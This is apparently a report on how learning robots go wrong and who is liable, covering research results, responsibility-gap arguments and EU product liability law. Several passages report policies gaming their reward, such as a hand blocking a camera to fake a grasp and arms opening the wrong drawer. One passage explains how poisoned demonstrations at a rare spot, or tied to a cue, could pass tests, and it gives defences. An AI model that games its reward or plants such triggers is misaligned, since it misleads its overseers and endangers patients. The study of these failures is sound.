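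The timing of a correction affects what the robot learns from it. An operator who waits for a mistake has to undo it first, so the recording includes the undoing as well as the task. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator a headset that showed the arm's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds, so that the operator could step in before a mistake. The training program then compared the rejected path with the one the arm took instead, and adjusted the policy towards the path taken.

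With five correction episodes per condition, this method achieved 70.3 per cent success with one type of policy, compared with 44.0 per cent for the usual method of correcting mistakes as they appear. With another type, it achieved 76.9 per cent, compared with 57.8 per cent. These gains come from the early corrections and the new training method together. In a separate comparison, policies trained on late corrections made about ten times as many needless recovery movements, such as backing away from an object.

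Recovery examples can still be valuable. In Wang and colleagues' trials, adding them raised the share of handovers that kept the wound properly open from 34 to 78 per cent. A program had pushed the simulated arm slightly off course and recorded a new path to the instrument. These examples may have helped so much because each recovery also moved the task forward. By contrast, a hospital robot that learned from late corrections might reverse in a busy corridor for no reason.

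### Rewards that score the wrong thing

A reward is an imperfect measure of what the designer wants, and reinforcement learning tends to produce behavior that earns the reward without achieving the designer's goal. Researchers call this reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a well-known example from 2017, in which people watched a robot hand on a screen, from only one angle, and judged whether it was holding an object. The program learned to earn the reward by placing the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp.

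Developers increasingly replace the human judge with a reward model, a network that scores camera images of an attempt against an instruction. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained entirely on such scores. The scores rose during training, but the robot never completed the task, because the network often signalled success too early.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found an error that is easier to miss than constant failure, because the robot improves at the same time. They trained policies in simulation for a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Some policies were trained with a reward model called Robometer, and others with the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete. They then tested the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row below.

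| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the completion record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Success rose with both rewards, but wrong-drawer failures nearly tripled only with Robometer. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two rewards is wide, from about 4 to 25 percentage points, but it excludes zero.

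Robometer had also seemed accurate beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy, it scored the success higher about 85 per cent of the time. When the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, the figure fell to 54 per cent, little better than chance. The average did not reveal this weakness because most failures were feeble attempts that were easy to recognise.

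Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard result about reinforcement learning that penalises a policy for moving too far from its starting point. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the probability of each kind of attempt by a factor that depends on its reward *r*:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

A smaller β allows the policy to change more. In simulation, the starting policy opened the right drawer in 17 per cent of attempts, with an average score of 0.64, and the wrong drawer in 14 per cent, with an average of 0.61. The remaining 69 per cent achieved little and averaged about 0.18. If every attempt of a given kind received the average score for that kind and β were 0.5, the shares would become about 30, 23 and 47 per cent. The measured shares after training were about 27 per cent for the right drawer and 25 for the wrong one. Wrong-drawer attempts can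 therefore become more common even if they score lower than successes, as long as they score above the average of the attempts they can replace.

This suggests that developers can check for the problem before training by running the starting policy, sorting the attempts by outcome and seeing whether the wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they compete with. The check was correct in all nine of the group's studies, including seven where the group made the prediction in advance. It needed at most 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

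Luo and colleagues also found a fix. After each simulated attempt, they put the objects that the instruction had not mentioned back in their original places and had Robometer score new images of the result, so an attempt that had opened the wrong drawer looked like one that had done nothing. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials on the real arm, and succeeded about as often as the other policies. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever another object moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

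The repair needs a simulator, and the check works only for failures that somebody has thought of. A hospital robot might score nearly as high for taking medicine to the wrong bed as for taking it to the right one. A developer who had never considered that error would see only a rising number of deliveries.

### Errors that simulation hides

A policy trained in simulation may depend on features of the simulation that the real world lacks. Wang and colleagues measured this by removing parts of their design one at a time. They trained every version entirely in simulation, then tested each one 50 times in simulation and 50 times on a real arm beside the model abdomen.

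| Version | Grasped in simulation | Grasped on the real arm | Kept the wound open on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| Without image masking | 88% | 22% | 12% |
| Without smoothed movement | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| Without a straight final approach | 84% | 68% | 36% |
| Without recovery demonstrations | 80% | 78% | 34% |

Image masking blanks out everything in the camera picture except the instrument. Without it, performance fell by six percentage points in simulation and 68 on the real arm, presumably because real drapes, hands and lighting looked different from the simulated ones. A developer who saw only the simulated results would have ranked the version without masking second of the five, though it was by far the worst on the real arm.

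The simulation also contained no soft tissue, so it could measure how far the instrument moved but not whether the wound stayed open. Even the complete system grasped the retractor in 90 per cent of real trials but preserved the surgeon's exposure in only 78 per cent.

The size of the gap varies with the task and the method. *UniBYD* (2025), which trained robot hands to handle objects, reports success rates above 95 per cent in simulation and an average of 62 per cent on the real robot. Success rates also don't show what kinds of failure occur. According to the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), two policies with the same success rate can differ in robustness, and some of their failures may be critical. In Wang and colleagues' trials without the straight final approach, 14 of the 16 misses happened because the arm touched something too early. In their trials without recovery demonstrations,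 7 of the 11 misses happened because the arm stopped short, which is the safer failure beside an open wound.

### Forgetting after an update

Training a released neural-network policy on a new task usually changes the weights that produce its existing skills, so the policy can lose an old skill while learning a new one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, tested this on real robot arms. They trained π0.5, a general-purpose model from Physical Intelligence, on five single-arm tasks, one after another, using 500 demonstrations for each. They then scored the model on each task from 0 to 100, with partial credit for completing some of the steps. For comparison, they trained a separate copy of the model on each task. They also tested experience replay,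 which mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into the training for each new one.

| Task, in order of training | Separate copies | One after another | One after another, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Hang a cup | 97.5 | 0 | 95 |
| Press a button | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Fold a towel | 52 | 32 | 96 |
| Push a box | 85 | 85 | 95 |
| Average | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 |

A manufacturer could overlook the problem by testing only the new skill. On the last task, pushing boxes, the model did as well as a copy trained only for that task, so only a repeat of the old tests would have revealed the damage. On five two-armed tasks, the average was 38.3 for training in succession, compared with 88.0 for separate copies and 97.2 with replay.

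Replay did not need much old data. The main experiment stored the equivalent of 20 per cent of one task's demonstrations, shared among all the earlier tasks, and used old examples in about one training step in five. With a store a tenth of that size, the robot still kept its old skills on average, but with a hundredth it lost about nine points. Using old examples in half the steps protected the old skills best but made it harder for the robot to learn new ones. When the researchers alternated one-armed and two-armed tasks, the usual setting did not protect the two-armed skills, and they had to replay those more often.

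Simulated experiments also support replay. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), two large models lost between 56 and 76 percentage points on earlier tasks without replay, but at most 8 with it. A few steps of retraining could restore skills that seemed to have disappeared, so the models had kept some of the underlying knowledge. But retraining can't protect a patient who encounters the robot before anyone notices the loss.

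Forgetting may also depend on how the robot learns. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a large pretrained model on successive simulated tasks, without replaying data from earlier ones. They restricted each update to a small, structured change in the weights and trained only on attempts by the current version of the model. In each of three sets of tasks, the model lost on average no more than about one percentage point on earlier tasks. Forgetting increased significantly when they removed the pretraining, the restriction on updates or the learning from the model's own attempts.

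A robot that improves through its own practice might therefore forget less than one that learns from new demonstrations. This result still needs confirmation on physical robots. Zhu and colleagues argue that the tasks in the usual simulated tests are too alike, and that the models may have seen similar data before the test. Their experiment didn't include reinforcement learning, so the two results don't contradict each other.

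### Feedback loops and shared updates

A robot that learns while working also influences the data it learns from. Suppose the hospital robot starts passing people more closely in one corridor to save time. At first, 5 per cent of them can't step aside, and the robot records a failure each time. After a few weeks, patients who are unsteady on their feet begin to avoid the corridor, and the recorded failure rate falls to 1 per cent. Close passes now look safer in the robot's records, so it makes them more often and drives away more of the vulnerable patients. Someone on crutches who returns to the corridor is in at least as much danger as before.

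This case is hypothetical, but it requires only that people adapt to the robot and that the robot's records leave out those who stay away. Collecting more of the robot's data from the same corridor won't correct the error. The hospital would need evidence that covers the people who stay away, such as a count of who used the corridor before the robot arrived or complaints from patients who now go another way.

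A fleet that shares one policy can spread such an error quickly. Suppose an update causes one harmful action in every 100,000 decisions. At ten decisions a second, a single robot would make this mistake about once every 2 hours and 47 minutes, while a fleet of 100 would make it about once every 100 seconds. If staff took an hour to notice and withdraw the update, the fleet would take 36 harmful actions on average. A trial on one robot would be much safer, but it would probably not reveal the mistake within an hour. It would have to run for more than eight hours to have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it at least once.

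A manufacturer could pool the robots' records at once but release the resulting policy to a few robots first. This would keep most of the benefit of shared learning, which is fewer exploratory mistakes. However, the other robots would run the older policy for longer, which is a drawback if the update corrects a dangerous fault.

### Careless and malicious teachers

Anyone who supplies demonstrations, corrections or scores can change what a robot does, including by accident. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) describes a robot that learned to fold cardboard boxes. The researchers recorded the original examples inside a cage and the later corrections without one. When they trained on the corrections alone, the policy learned to associate them with the missing cage, an irrelevant difference, and got worse, even though the corrections themselves may have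 been good.

Their remedy was to keep the recording of each whole attempt, including the parts the robot had carried out itself, but give more weight to the corrections. This worked better than training on either whole attempts or corrections alone. *Pixel-UMI* also supports keeping the whole recording. After two rounds, policies trained on complete corrected attempts reached 79.8 per cent of the task, while those trained only on the corrected segments reached 69.8 per cent. A hospital that records corrections only on its busiest ward might have the same problem if the robot linked the corrected behaviour with that ward's floor or lighting.

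A malicious teacher can do more harm with less data by concentrating on a rare situation. Suppose the training program sets the robot's speed at each place to the average speed demonstrated there. If 10 of 10,000 demonstrations show the robot driving at 2 metres a second instead of 0.5, and they are spread evenly over the building, the average speed rises by only 0.0015 metres a second. But if all ten take place at one doorway with only 20 honest demonstrations, the average speed there doubles to 1 metre a second. An overall test score would hardly change, because the robot spends very little time at that doorway. Corrupted data can also link the bad action to a particular cue, so that the robot behaves normally in every test without that cue.

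One defence is to use a statistic that a few extreme examples can't move. The median of the 30 speeds at the doorway is still 0.5 metres a second, and the attacker would need at least 20 false demonstrations to change that. Manufacturers can also limit how much any one teacher contributes, record who supplied each example so that they can remove it later, and keep a set of trusted test cases that no teacher can alter.

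These measures can also discard good data. Suppose 20 of the demonstrations at the doorway come from staff who drove through at the usual speed, and 10 come from a physiotherapist who slowed down because patients on crutches often come out of it. The median will still be the usual speed. A program that uses only the numbers can't distinguish her demonstrations from an attacker's, so somebody who knows the ward has to check the unusual examples before the program discards them.

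## How learning-phase errors differ from design defects

After a robot injures someone, its manufacturer must work out what to correct, and a court may have to decide who pays. Both tasks are usually simpler when the fault lies in the design. If engineers gave the hospital delivery robot brakes too weak for a full load, every robot of that model has the flaw. A braking test will reveal it each time, an investigator can find the faulty calculation, and stronger brakes will fix it. An error that one robot learned in one corridor is harder to identify.

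| | Design defect | Learning-phase error |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A choice the designers made | Exploration, incomplete learning or a learned change |
| Presence | Every unit built to the design | Sometimes one robot, sometimes every robot that shares the policy |
| Reproducibility | The same test shows the fault each time | The error may vanish when the policy changes, unless someone kept a copy |
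| Traceability | Investigators can find the faulty part, calculation or line of code | The error has no single location in the network, so investigators infer it from behaviour |
| Repair | Correct the design, then recall or update the units | Retrain, restore an older policy or limit the robot's actions, then repeat the old tests |

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, explains the difference in traceability by comparing kinds of software. An expert system, such as one that diagnoses engine faults, stores its knowledge as written rules, so an engineer can read a bad rule and correct it. A neural network has no such rules to read, and if the robot is still learning, the network may change before engineers have finished testing it. Matthias overstates the contrast by claiming that programmers can always identify, isolate and fix the errors in a conventional program. Large hand-written programs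 can hide faults for years, so the difference is one of degree.

Several of the contrasts weaken once a developer freezes the policy. If a robot arm has learned from a flawed reward to open the wrong drawer, every arm that runs the policy will make the same error, and engineers can reproduce it at will. The error then differs from a design defect mainly in its origin, and even that can be ambiguous, because a designer chose the reward.

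### A robot dog that learns to gallop

Matthias's best-known example shows how ambiguous the distinction between a learning error and a design defect can be. In 1999 Sony began selling AIBO, a toy robot dog that could learn to respond to words. In experiments, some using modified dogs that were not on sale, it also learned new ways of walking when its built-in gait worked badly on thick carpets. Matthias imagines an advanced version that keeps changing its gait to improve its overall performance. It discovers that galloping makes the battery last longer because its feet rub less against the floor. While running around an apartment, it collides with a small child and injures him.

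The gallop looks like a learning-phase error in origin because nobody at the factory programmed it, but somebody did decide that battery life should count as good performance. Matthias doesn't describe the rest of the reward, though the dog's behaviour suggests that running into people carried little or no penalty.

At first only this robot dog gallops, but galloping presumably saves energy in other apartments too, so other dogs will probably discover it in time. The habit could then become almost as common as a design defect. A clumsy stride that a dog tries once while exploring could also trip a child, but it might never happen again in any dog.

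Investigators could reproduce the gallop if they had a copy of the dog's policy from the day of the accident. Without a copy, they might have only a dog that has since learned to do something else. They could trace the gallop to the reward by showing that dogs trained with the same reward repeatedly learn to gallop, though they would not find it at any particular place in the network.

Erasing the robot dog's memory would restore its original walk, but the dog would probably learn to gallop again. To prevent this permanently, the manufacturer would have to change the design, by changing the reward, limiting the dog's speed or preventing it from changing its gait.

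### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias asked who should be held responsible for the child's injury. He argues that responsibility normally lies with whoever has control. A manual describes what a machine will do, and an owner who uses the machine accordingly takes over control of it and accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. In some accidents nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. One example is a vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole during a sandstorm while a technician steers it from Earth, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive.

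Matthias thinks that learning machines upset this arrangement. His argument starts with machines that learn while in use. Suppose a tower with 90 floors and 16 lifts hosts a week-long conference on floor 34. The lifts should learn to wait there during the conference and stop afterwards, which they can do only by learning in the building itself. Training therefore never gives way to ordinary use, so no manual can describe the finished behaviour. Matthias expected that practically useful machines would have to work like this. That has not held for robots so far, since most robots in use in 2026 run a policy that stays fixed between updates. His argument therefore applies mainly to the minority that learn on the job.

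From this he infers that learning requires errors, so a designer can't remove them without stopping the learning. The bounds on exploration support this inference, although a designer can avoid some of the errors by accepting a less than perfect lift.

As the machine learns, some control over it passes from the designer to the environment. How the lifts behave next month depends on who uses them this month, which nobody can predict in detail. A human supervisor may be unable to help if the machine reacts too fast or has better information. The designer still keeps a good deal of control, including over the sensors, the reward and the range of possible movements. Matthias himself accepts that the designer of a neural network still determines its structure and the meaning of its inputs and outputs.

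The last premise is that responsibility requires control. People can justly be held responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. Neither the dog's manufacturer nor the parents knew that this dog would gallop into this child. If nobody had enough control, nobody can justly be held responsible for the injury, which Matthias calls the responsibility gap. He considers it unrealistic to give up such machines, because tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for fixed programs.

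### Liability without control

Marino and Tamburrini agree that manufacturers may be unable to predict what a learning robot will do, but they reject the last premise. They argue that a person needs control to deserve moral blame, but that the law has long held people liable without it. Parents may have to pay for damage their children cause, pet owners for damage by their animals and factory owners for damage by their workers. Producers of goods can be held liable on even weaker causal grounds, under the old principle *ubi commoda ibi incommoda* (whoever takes the benefits should also bear the burdens). In such cases society has to decide what damage might occur, whether it can tolerate that damage and how to share the cost of compensation.

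Some of their examples fit the robot dog better than others. The parents in their example failed to educate or supervise a child properly, so there is some fault on their part. The comparison with pet owners would put the burden on the injured child's family, who earn nothing from selling robot dogs and can't change how the dogs learn. The comparison with producers is the most convincing, because the manufacturer profits from every dog and can spread the cost of accidents over all of them.

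The reply shows that the child can receive compensation even if nobody deserves blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so this removes a large part of his conclusion. It leaves open whether anything is wrong when a machine injures a child, an insurer pays, and nobody has done anything they should apologise for.

The philosopher Peter Königs thinks that responsibility gaps are little cause for worry. Champagne's *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025) sets out this view in order to attack it. Königs grants that such gaps may arise, but argues that they do so only where nobody was careless or malicious. If an engineer was negligent, the engineer is to blame, however independently the machine acted. Manufacturers would therefore still have a reason to take care.

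Champagne replies that a responsibility gap can't be harmless, any more than a calamity can happen without bothering anyone. People assign blame partly to deter harm, so being unable to assign it is bad in itself. He also argues that nobody can take precautions against a robot that really makes its own decisions, and that an accident with such a robot would not be a malfunction, because its makers built it to decide for itself.

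This defence keeps the gap but makes it very rare. Champagne reserves the word "autonomous" for robots with something like free will, and says that nobody has built one yet. He adds that a robot was not truly autonomous if its manufacturer had some input into the particular deed. The robot dog fails this test, since its manufacturer chose what the dog would try to improve. Königs's view suits existing robots better, but it works only if someone can find out whether the manufacturer was careless, which can be difficult when the error was learned.

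### Releasing a robot that explores is a design choice

The manufacturer chose to sell a robot dog that would experiment with its gait in homes with small children, although it did not choose the gallop itself. That decision has all the features of a design defect. It affects every dog, investigators can trace it to the people who made it, and the manufacturer can reverse it. Many learning-phase errors are design defects of this kind, where the defect lies in the decision to let the robot learn in a particular setting rather than in the specific behavior it learns.

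Matthias comes close to conceding the point in a footnote. He writes that the manufacturer of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it if the manual does not properly describe the dangers. He treats this as a separate matter, and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. But the two matters are hard to separate. If a company sells 100,000 dogs, each with a one in 10,000 chance of injuring a child in any given year, it should expect ten injuries a year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of a year without any is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. The company can therefore be almost certain that some children will be hurt, even though it can't know which ones.

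Matthias anticipated this kind of answer and rejected it. He thought a statistic, such as 97 per cent of lifts working within 1 per cent of their best performance, was useless for deciding who is responsible, because it does not guarantee that a particular lift will work properly. The disagreement is over whether responsibility requires control over the particular accident or only over the risk. Under the first standard, the company is not responsible. Under the second, it is responsible whenever it could reasonably have reduced the risk. The second seems fairer, because the company makes decisions about the whole fleet and profits from all of it.

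The objection that learning-phase errors are really design defects applies to the legged robot that began to gallop, since anyone who rewards a robot for saving energy should expect it to change how it moves. It also applies to a delivery robot that swerves at random beside patients, a robot that learned only from recordings of the day shift, and an update that erases an old skill unnoticed because the manufacturer tested only the new one. In each case, the manufacturer could have foreseen the kind of error, though not exactly when it would happen, and could have chosen differently.

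Errors that someone other than the manufacturer teaches the robot are harder to classify. If an owner trains a robot dog to chase visitors, the manufacturer is at most responsible for making this too easy. An attacker who plants false demonstrations is plainly more to blame than the manufacturer, although the manufacturer may have failed to protect the robot.

Some errors will also remain after the manufacturer has limited exploration and tested widely, and when no safer design would have done the job. Calling these design defects would make every learning machine defective by definition, and the term would no longer distinguish careful manufacturers from careless ones. Medicines raise the same difficulty, since a company can test a drug thoroughly and publish its side effects, and a few patients will still suffer them. Harm without a defect is therefore not new, but learning machines make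 it harder to establish afterwards whether an accident is an example of it.

### How product liability law sorts defects

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by defective products, often without proof that anyone was careless. Lawyers commonly distinguish three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect occurs when a unit departs from its intended design, such as when one delivery robot leaves the factory with a cracked wheel. A design defect affects the whole model, and a warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger. A learned error can look like a manufacturing defect because it may affect a single robot, but that robot has not departed from its design, because it was designed to change with experience.

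In the United States, whether a learning-phase error counts as a design defect depends largely on state law, and courts mainly use two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Parents presumably don't expect a toy to charge at a toddler, but it is less obvious what they should expect from a toy marketed for its ability to change.

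Under the risk-utility test, a court considers whether the dangers of the design outweighed its benefits, and usually whether a safer design was practical. The child's family could propose a speed limit, or a gait that the manufacturer freezes before sale, and the court would weigh the injuries these changes might prevent against the loss of battery life and usefulness. This test suits learning machines quite well, because nobody has to explain how the network arrived at the gallop. It also fits the distinction above, because an error that no practical alternative would have prevented is difficult to call a design defect.

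The European Union uses a single standard for defects. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court therefore doesn't have to decide whether the gallop was a design or manufacturing fault. A breach of safety duties before sale also counts toward a finding of defect. Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues (2026) note in *EU Trends and Developments* that failing to meet the EU's safety rules for machinery or AI bears directly on whether a court finds a product defective.

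Whether a fault affects one unit or every unit still matters for evidence. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes recitals, introductory paragraphs that explain the legislators' aims. One would allow a court to find a product defective without examining it, if it comes from the same production series as a product already proven defective. This greatly helps someone injured by a robot with weak brakes. It helps less if each robot learned separately, because one robot's learned behavior doesn't prove that another learned the same behavior. The claimant would then do better to argue that the shared learning program is the defect.

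### EU liability for products that continue to learn

Under Article 7 of the Directive, a court judging whether a product is defective must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale or first use. A recital adds that people may legitimately expect a product's designers to have prevented hazardous behaviour, so a manufacturer who gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it does. The legislators have in effect accepted the argument that releasing such a machine is a design choice. Recitals guide courts in interpreting a law but do not bind them as its articles do.

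The new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that first go on sale or into use on or after 9 December 2026. Its original text said "after 9 December", while the 1985 rules covered products sold before that date, so neither would have covered a robot first sold on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December". Older products stay under the 1985 rules, and the two regimes will operate side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

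Member states also have to turn the Directive into national law, and they have moved at different speeds. In late October 2026, Germany was well advanced and Spain was at an early stage. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December. Britain may follow the EU. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) describes a proposal by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to treat software and AI systems as products. The consultation runs until January 2027.

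If the robot dog injured a child under the new rules, the family would claim against the manufacturer, or against the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. They would not have to show that anyone was careless. A warning in the manual would not be enough to protect the manufacturer, because the recitals rule out escaping liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The manufacturer would also struggle to argue that the child got in the way, since foreseeable use includes children's foreseeable behaviour. If the parents had carelessly left the robot running, that would not reduce the child's claim, because Article 13 does not let a third party's conduct count against the injured person.

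Only people can claim under the Directive, so a hospital could not use it to recover the cost of its own broken equipment. The Directive covers death, injury and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss. Matthias also imagines an executive who misses an important meeting because a learning lift leaves him waiting on floor 34 for half an hour. He would get nothing under the Directive, though national law might help him.

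Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence could otherwise protect a company whose robot was safe when sold but later learned something dangerous. Article 11 removes it where the defect comes from software that is still within the manufacturer's control, and the recitals extend this to machine-learning algorithms. A manufacturer that can send software updates keeps control for this purpose, even if it never sends one. So a company that retrains a fleet of delivery robots from the cloud would find it very hard to use this defence for behaviour the robots learned after delivery.

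The manufacturer's liability is less certain if a robot dog learns entirely by itself, with no connection to the company. The company could argue that the gallop arose after the sale and outside its control. The family would answer that the dog was able to learn a dangerous gait from the start, and the recital on unexpected behaviour supports this argument. Courts have not yet settled the question.

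Learning can also make a robot legally a new product. If continuous learning changes a product substantially, then under the recitals it counts as having gone on the market again at the time of the change. The time limit for claims, normally ten years from the first sale, would then restart. In general, a modification is substantial if it alters the product's performance or purpose in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. The date of a substantial change may be hard to determine when a robot's policy changes slightly every few seconds.

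Proving a defect is probably the greatest difficulty for someone injured by a learning robot, and the Directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product lacks a legally required record of its operation. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect was likely and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can contest all these presumptions, which will be easier if it has kept a copy of every policy its robots have run instead of letting the robots overwrite them.

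### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Manufacturers can also use the development risk defence. A company is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. The relevant period includes the time the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A company that can still update its robots would therefore be wise to keep up with research after selling them.

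Nobody can predict exactly what a learning machine will learn, but its manufacturer may still be able to discover a defect, so the defence suits these machines less well than it first appears to. The robot dog's manufacturer could not have known when a dog would hit a child, but it could have let some dogs run around a furnished room for a few weeks and watched what happened to their gait. It could also have learned of the risk from Matthias, who published the scenario in 2004.

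Rare errors are more difficult. If the delivery robot makes a certain mistake once in a billion decisions, a single robot making ten decisions a second would have to run for about nine and a half years to have a 95 per cent chance of showing it. A hundred robots would need about five weeks. The test is possible but expensive. Article 11 refers to the state of knowledge and doesn't mention cost, so a company that skipped the test because of its price should not succeed with the defence. A court might be more sympathetic if the error arose only in circumstances nobody had thought to test.

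Member states can also exclude the defence by keeping existing laws that do so, or by introducing new ones for particular categories of product if this serves the public interest and is proportionate. The same robot could therefore injure two people in the same way in different member states, and only one of them might receive compensation.

### Liability for the people who train robots

The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) proposed that liability should in principle reflect how many instructions people had given the robot and how autonomous it was. The more capable of learning a robot was, and the longer its training had lasted, "the greater the responsibility of its trainer should be".

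Training time is a poor measure of influence on a robot's behaviour, even though somebody who has trained a robot for months has probably shaped it more than somebody who switched it on yesterday. In AgiBot's trial, three hours of learning on the job changed the robots' success rate far more than 80 hours of human demonstrations did. A scale based on time could also discourage careful training, because hospital staff who spent an extra month showing the delivery robot how to pass patients at night would take on more responsibility for a robot that was probably safer.

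The robot dog taught itself to gallop, so it has no trainer in the ordinary sense. The Parliament warned against confusing skills that come from training with those that come from a robot's own learning, but it did not propose a corresponding rule for self-taught skills. It insisted that for now a human, not a robot, must be responsible. It also asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, compensation funds and, in the long run, a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. An electronic person would need its own money to pay for the damage it caused, and that money would have to come from the companies and owners who could have paid directly.

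The resolution was a non-binding request for legislation. The 2024 Directive contains neither electronic persons nor a scale based on training time. A trainer may still become liable under it, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service counts as its manufacturer. A company that retrained used delivery robots and resold them would be a clear example. A hospital that retrained its own robots might also qualify, but the wording is less clear about modified products that stay with the same user.

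If a trainer was careless but does not count as a manufacturer, an injured person has to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some of these claims easier, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for trying again. In late October 2026, MEPs were divided over bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

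## Limiting what a robot may do while it learns

A manufacturer can let a robot learn from its own actions and still restrict which actions it may try. The simplest restrictions are fixed, such as a low top speed or a ban on entering a particular ward. European machinery rules require limits on task and movement for some machines. But a delivery robot that always drives slowly enough to be safe around patients on crutches will be needlessly slow in an empty corridor at night, so engineers have developed limits that vary with the situation. These limits all rely on information that people supply in advance, such as a braking distance or a set of recorded accidents, and can fail if it is wrong.

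### A budget for collisions

The obvious way to discourage collisions is to subtract reward points for each one, but the designer has to guess how many. If the penalty is too small, the robot will accept collisions in exchange for speed. If it is too large, the robot may learn to stay at its charging station. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer state an acceptable number of collisions instead. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines the task as finding the policy π that achieves

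maximum J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the expected total reward, as before. J_C(π) is the expected total cost, and *d* is its limit. For the hospital robot, the cost could be the number of collisions on a trip. The designer can add other costs, such as one for blocking a fire door, each with its own limit.

A popular way to solve this problem is to turn the limit into a price. The training program looks for a policy that maximises

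J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the price of one collision in reward points, and the program adjusts it during training:

1. The robot makes a batch of trips with its current policy, and the program records the rewards and collisions.
2. The program adjusts the policy to earn more reward after paying λ for each collision.
3. If the average cost was above *d*, the program raises λ. If it was below *d*, the program lowers λ, though never below zero.
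4. The program repeats these steps until the policy and the price settle down.

Suppose fast driving earns the robot 12 points and causes 0.03 collisions per trip, while slow driving earns 10 points and causes 0.005. Always driving fast would exceed a limit of 0.01 collisions per trip. But fast driving earns 2 extra points for 0.025 extra collisions, so the robot will prefer it until the penalty for a collision, λ, reaches 80 points. If λ starts at zero and rises by 2 after each batch of 100 fast trips, it will take 40 batches to reach 80, and the robot will have caused about 120 collisions by then.

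Raising the penalty λ ten times as fast would cut the number of collisions to about 12. But λ would then fluctuate by chance, because a batch of 100 slow trips usually contains either one collision or none. At either rate, the limit applies to the trained policy, not to the trips the robot makes during training. A manufacturer that uses this method alone should therefore train the robot in simulation.

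The finished policy will also tend to cause as many collisions as the limit allows. In this example, the best permitted policy drives fast on one trip in five, which causes 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.01 collisions a trip, exactly the limit. If the hospital's 100 robots each made 30 trips a day, they could hit 30 people or objects every day and still comply.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the standard problem, in which the limit also applies only to the expected (average) cost, regardless of how that cost is spread across trips. Over 1,000 trips, ten trips with one collision each and a single trip with ten collisions both average 0.01 collisions per trip. As with the PAC guarantee, the designer has to add weights to make serious accidents count for more.

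Discounting later costs can weaken the limit much further. *Constrained Policy Optimization* does this, as reinforcement learning often does, by multiplying a cost by a factor γ for each step that passes before it occurs. If γ is 0.99 and the robot takes ten decisions a second, a collision one minute into a trip counts as 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.0024 of a collision. A robot that hit somebody one minute into every trip would therefore satisfy a limit of 0.01. Designers can avoid this by counting every collision on a trip in full.

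### Safety filters

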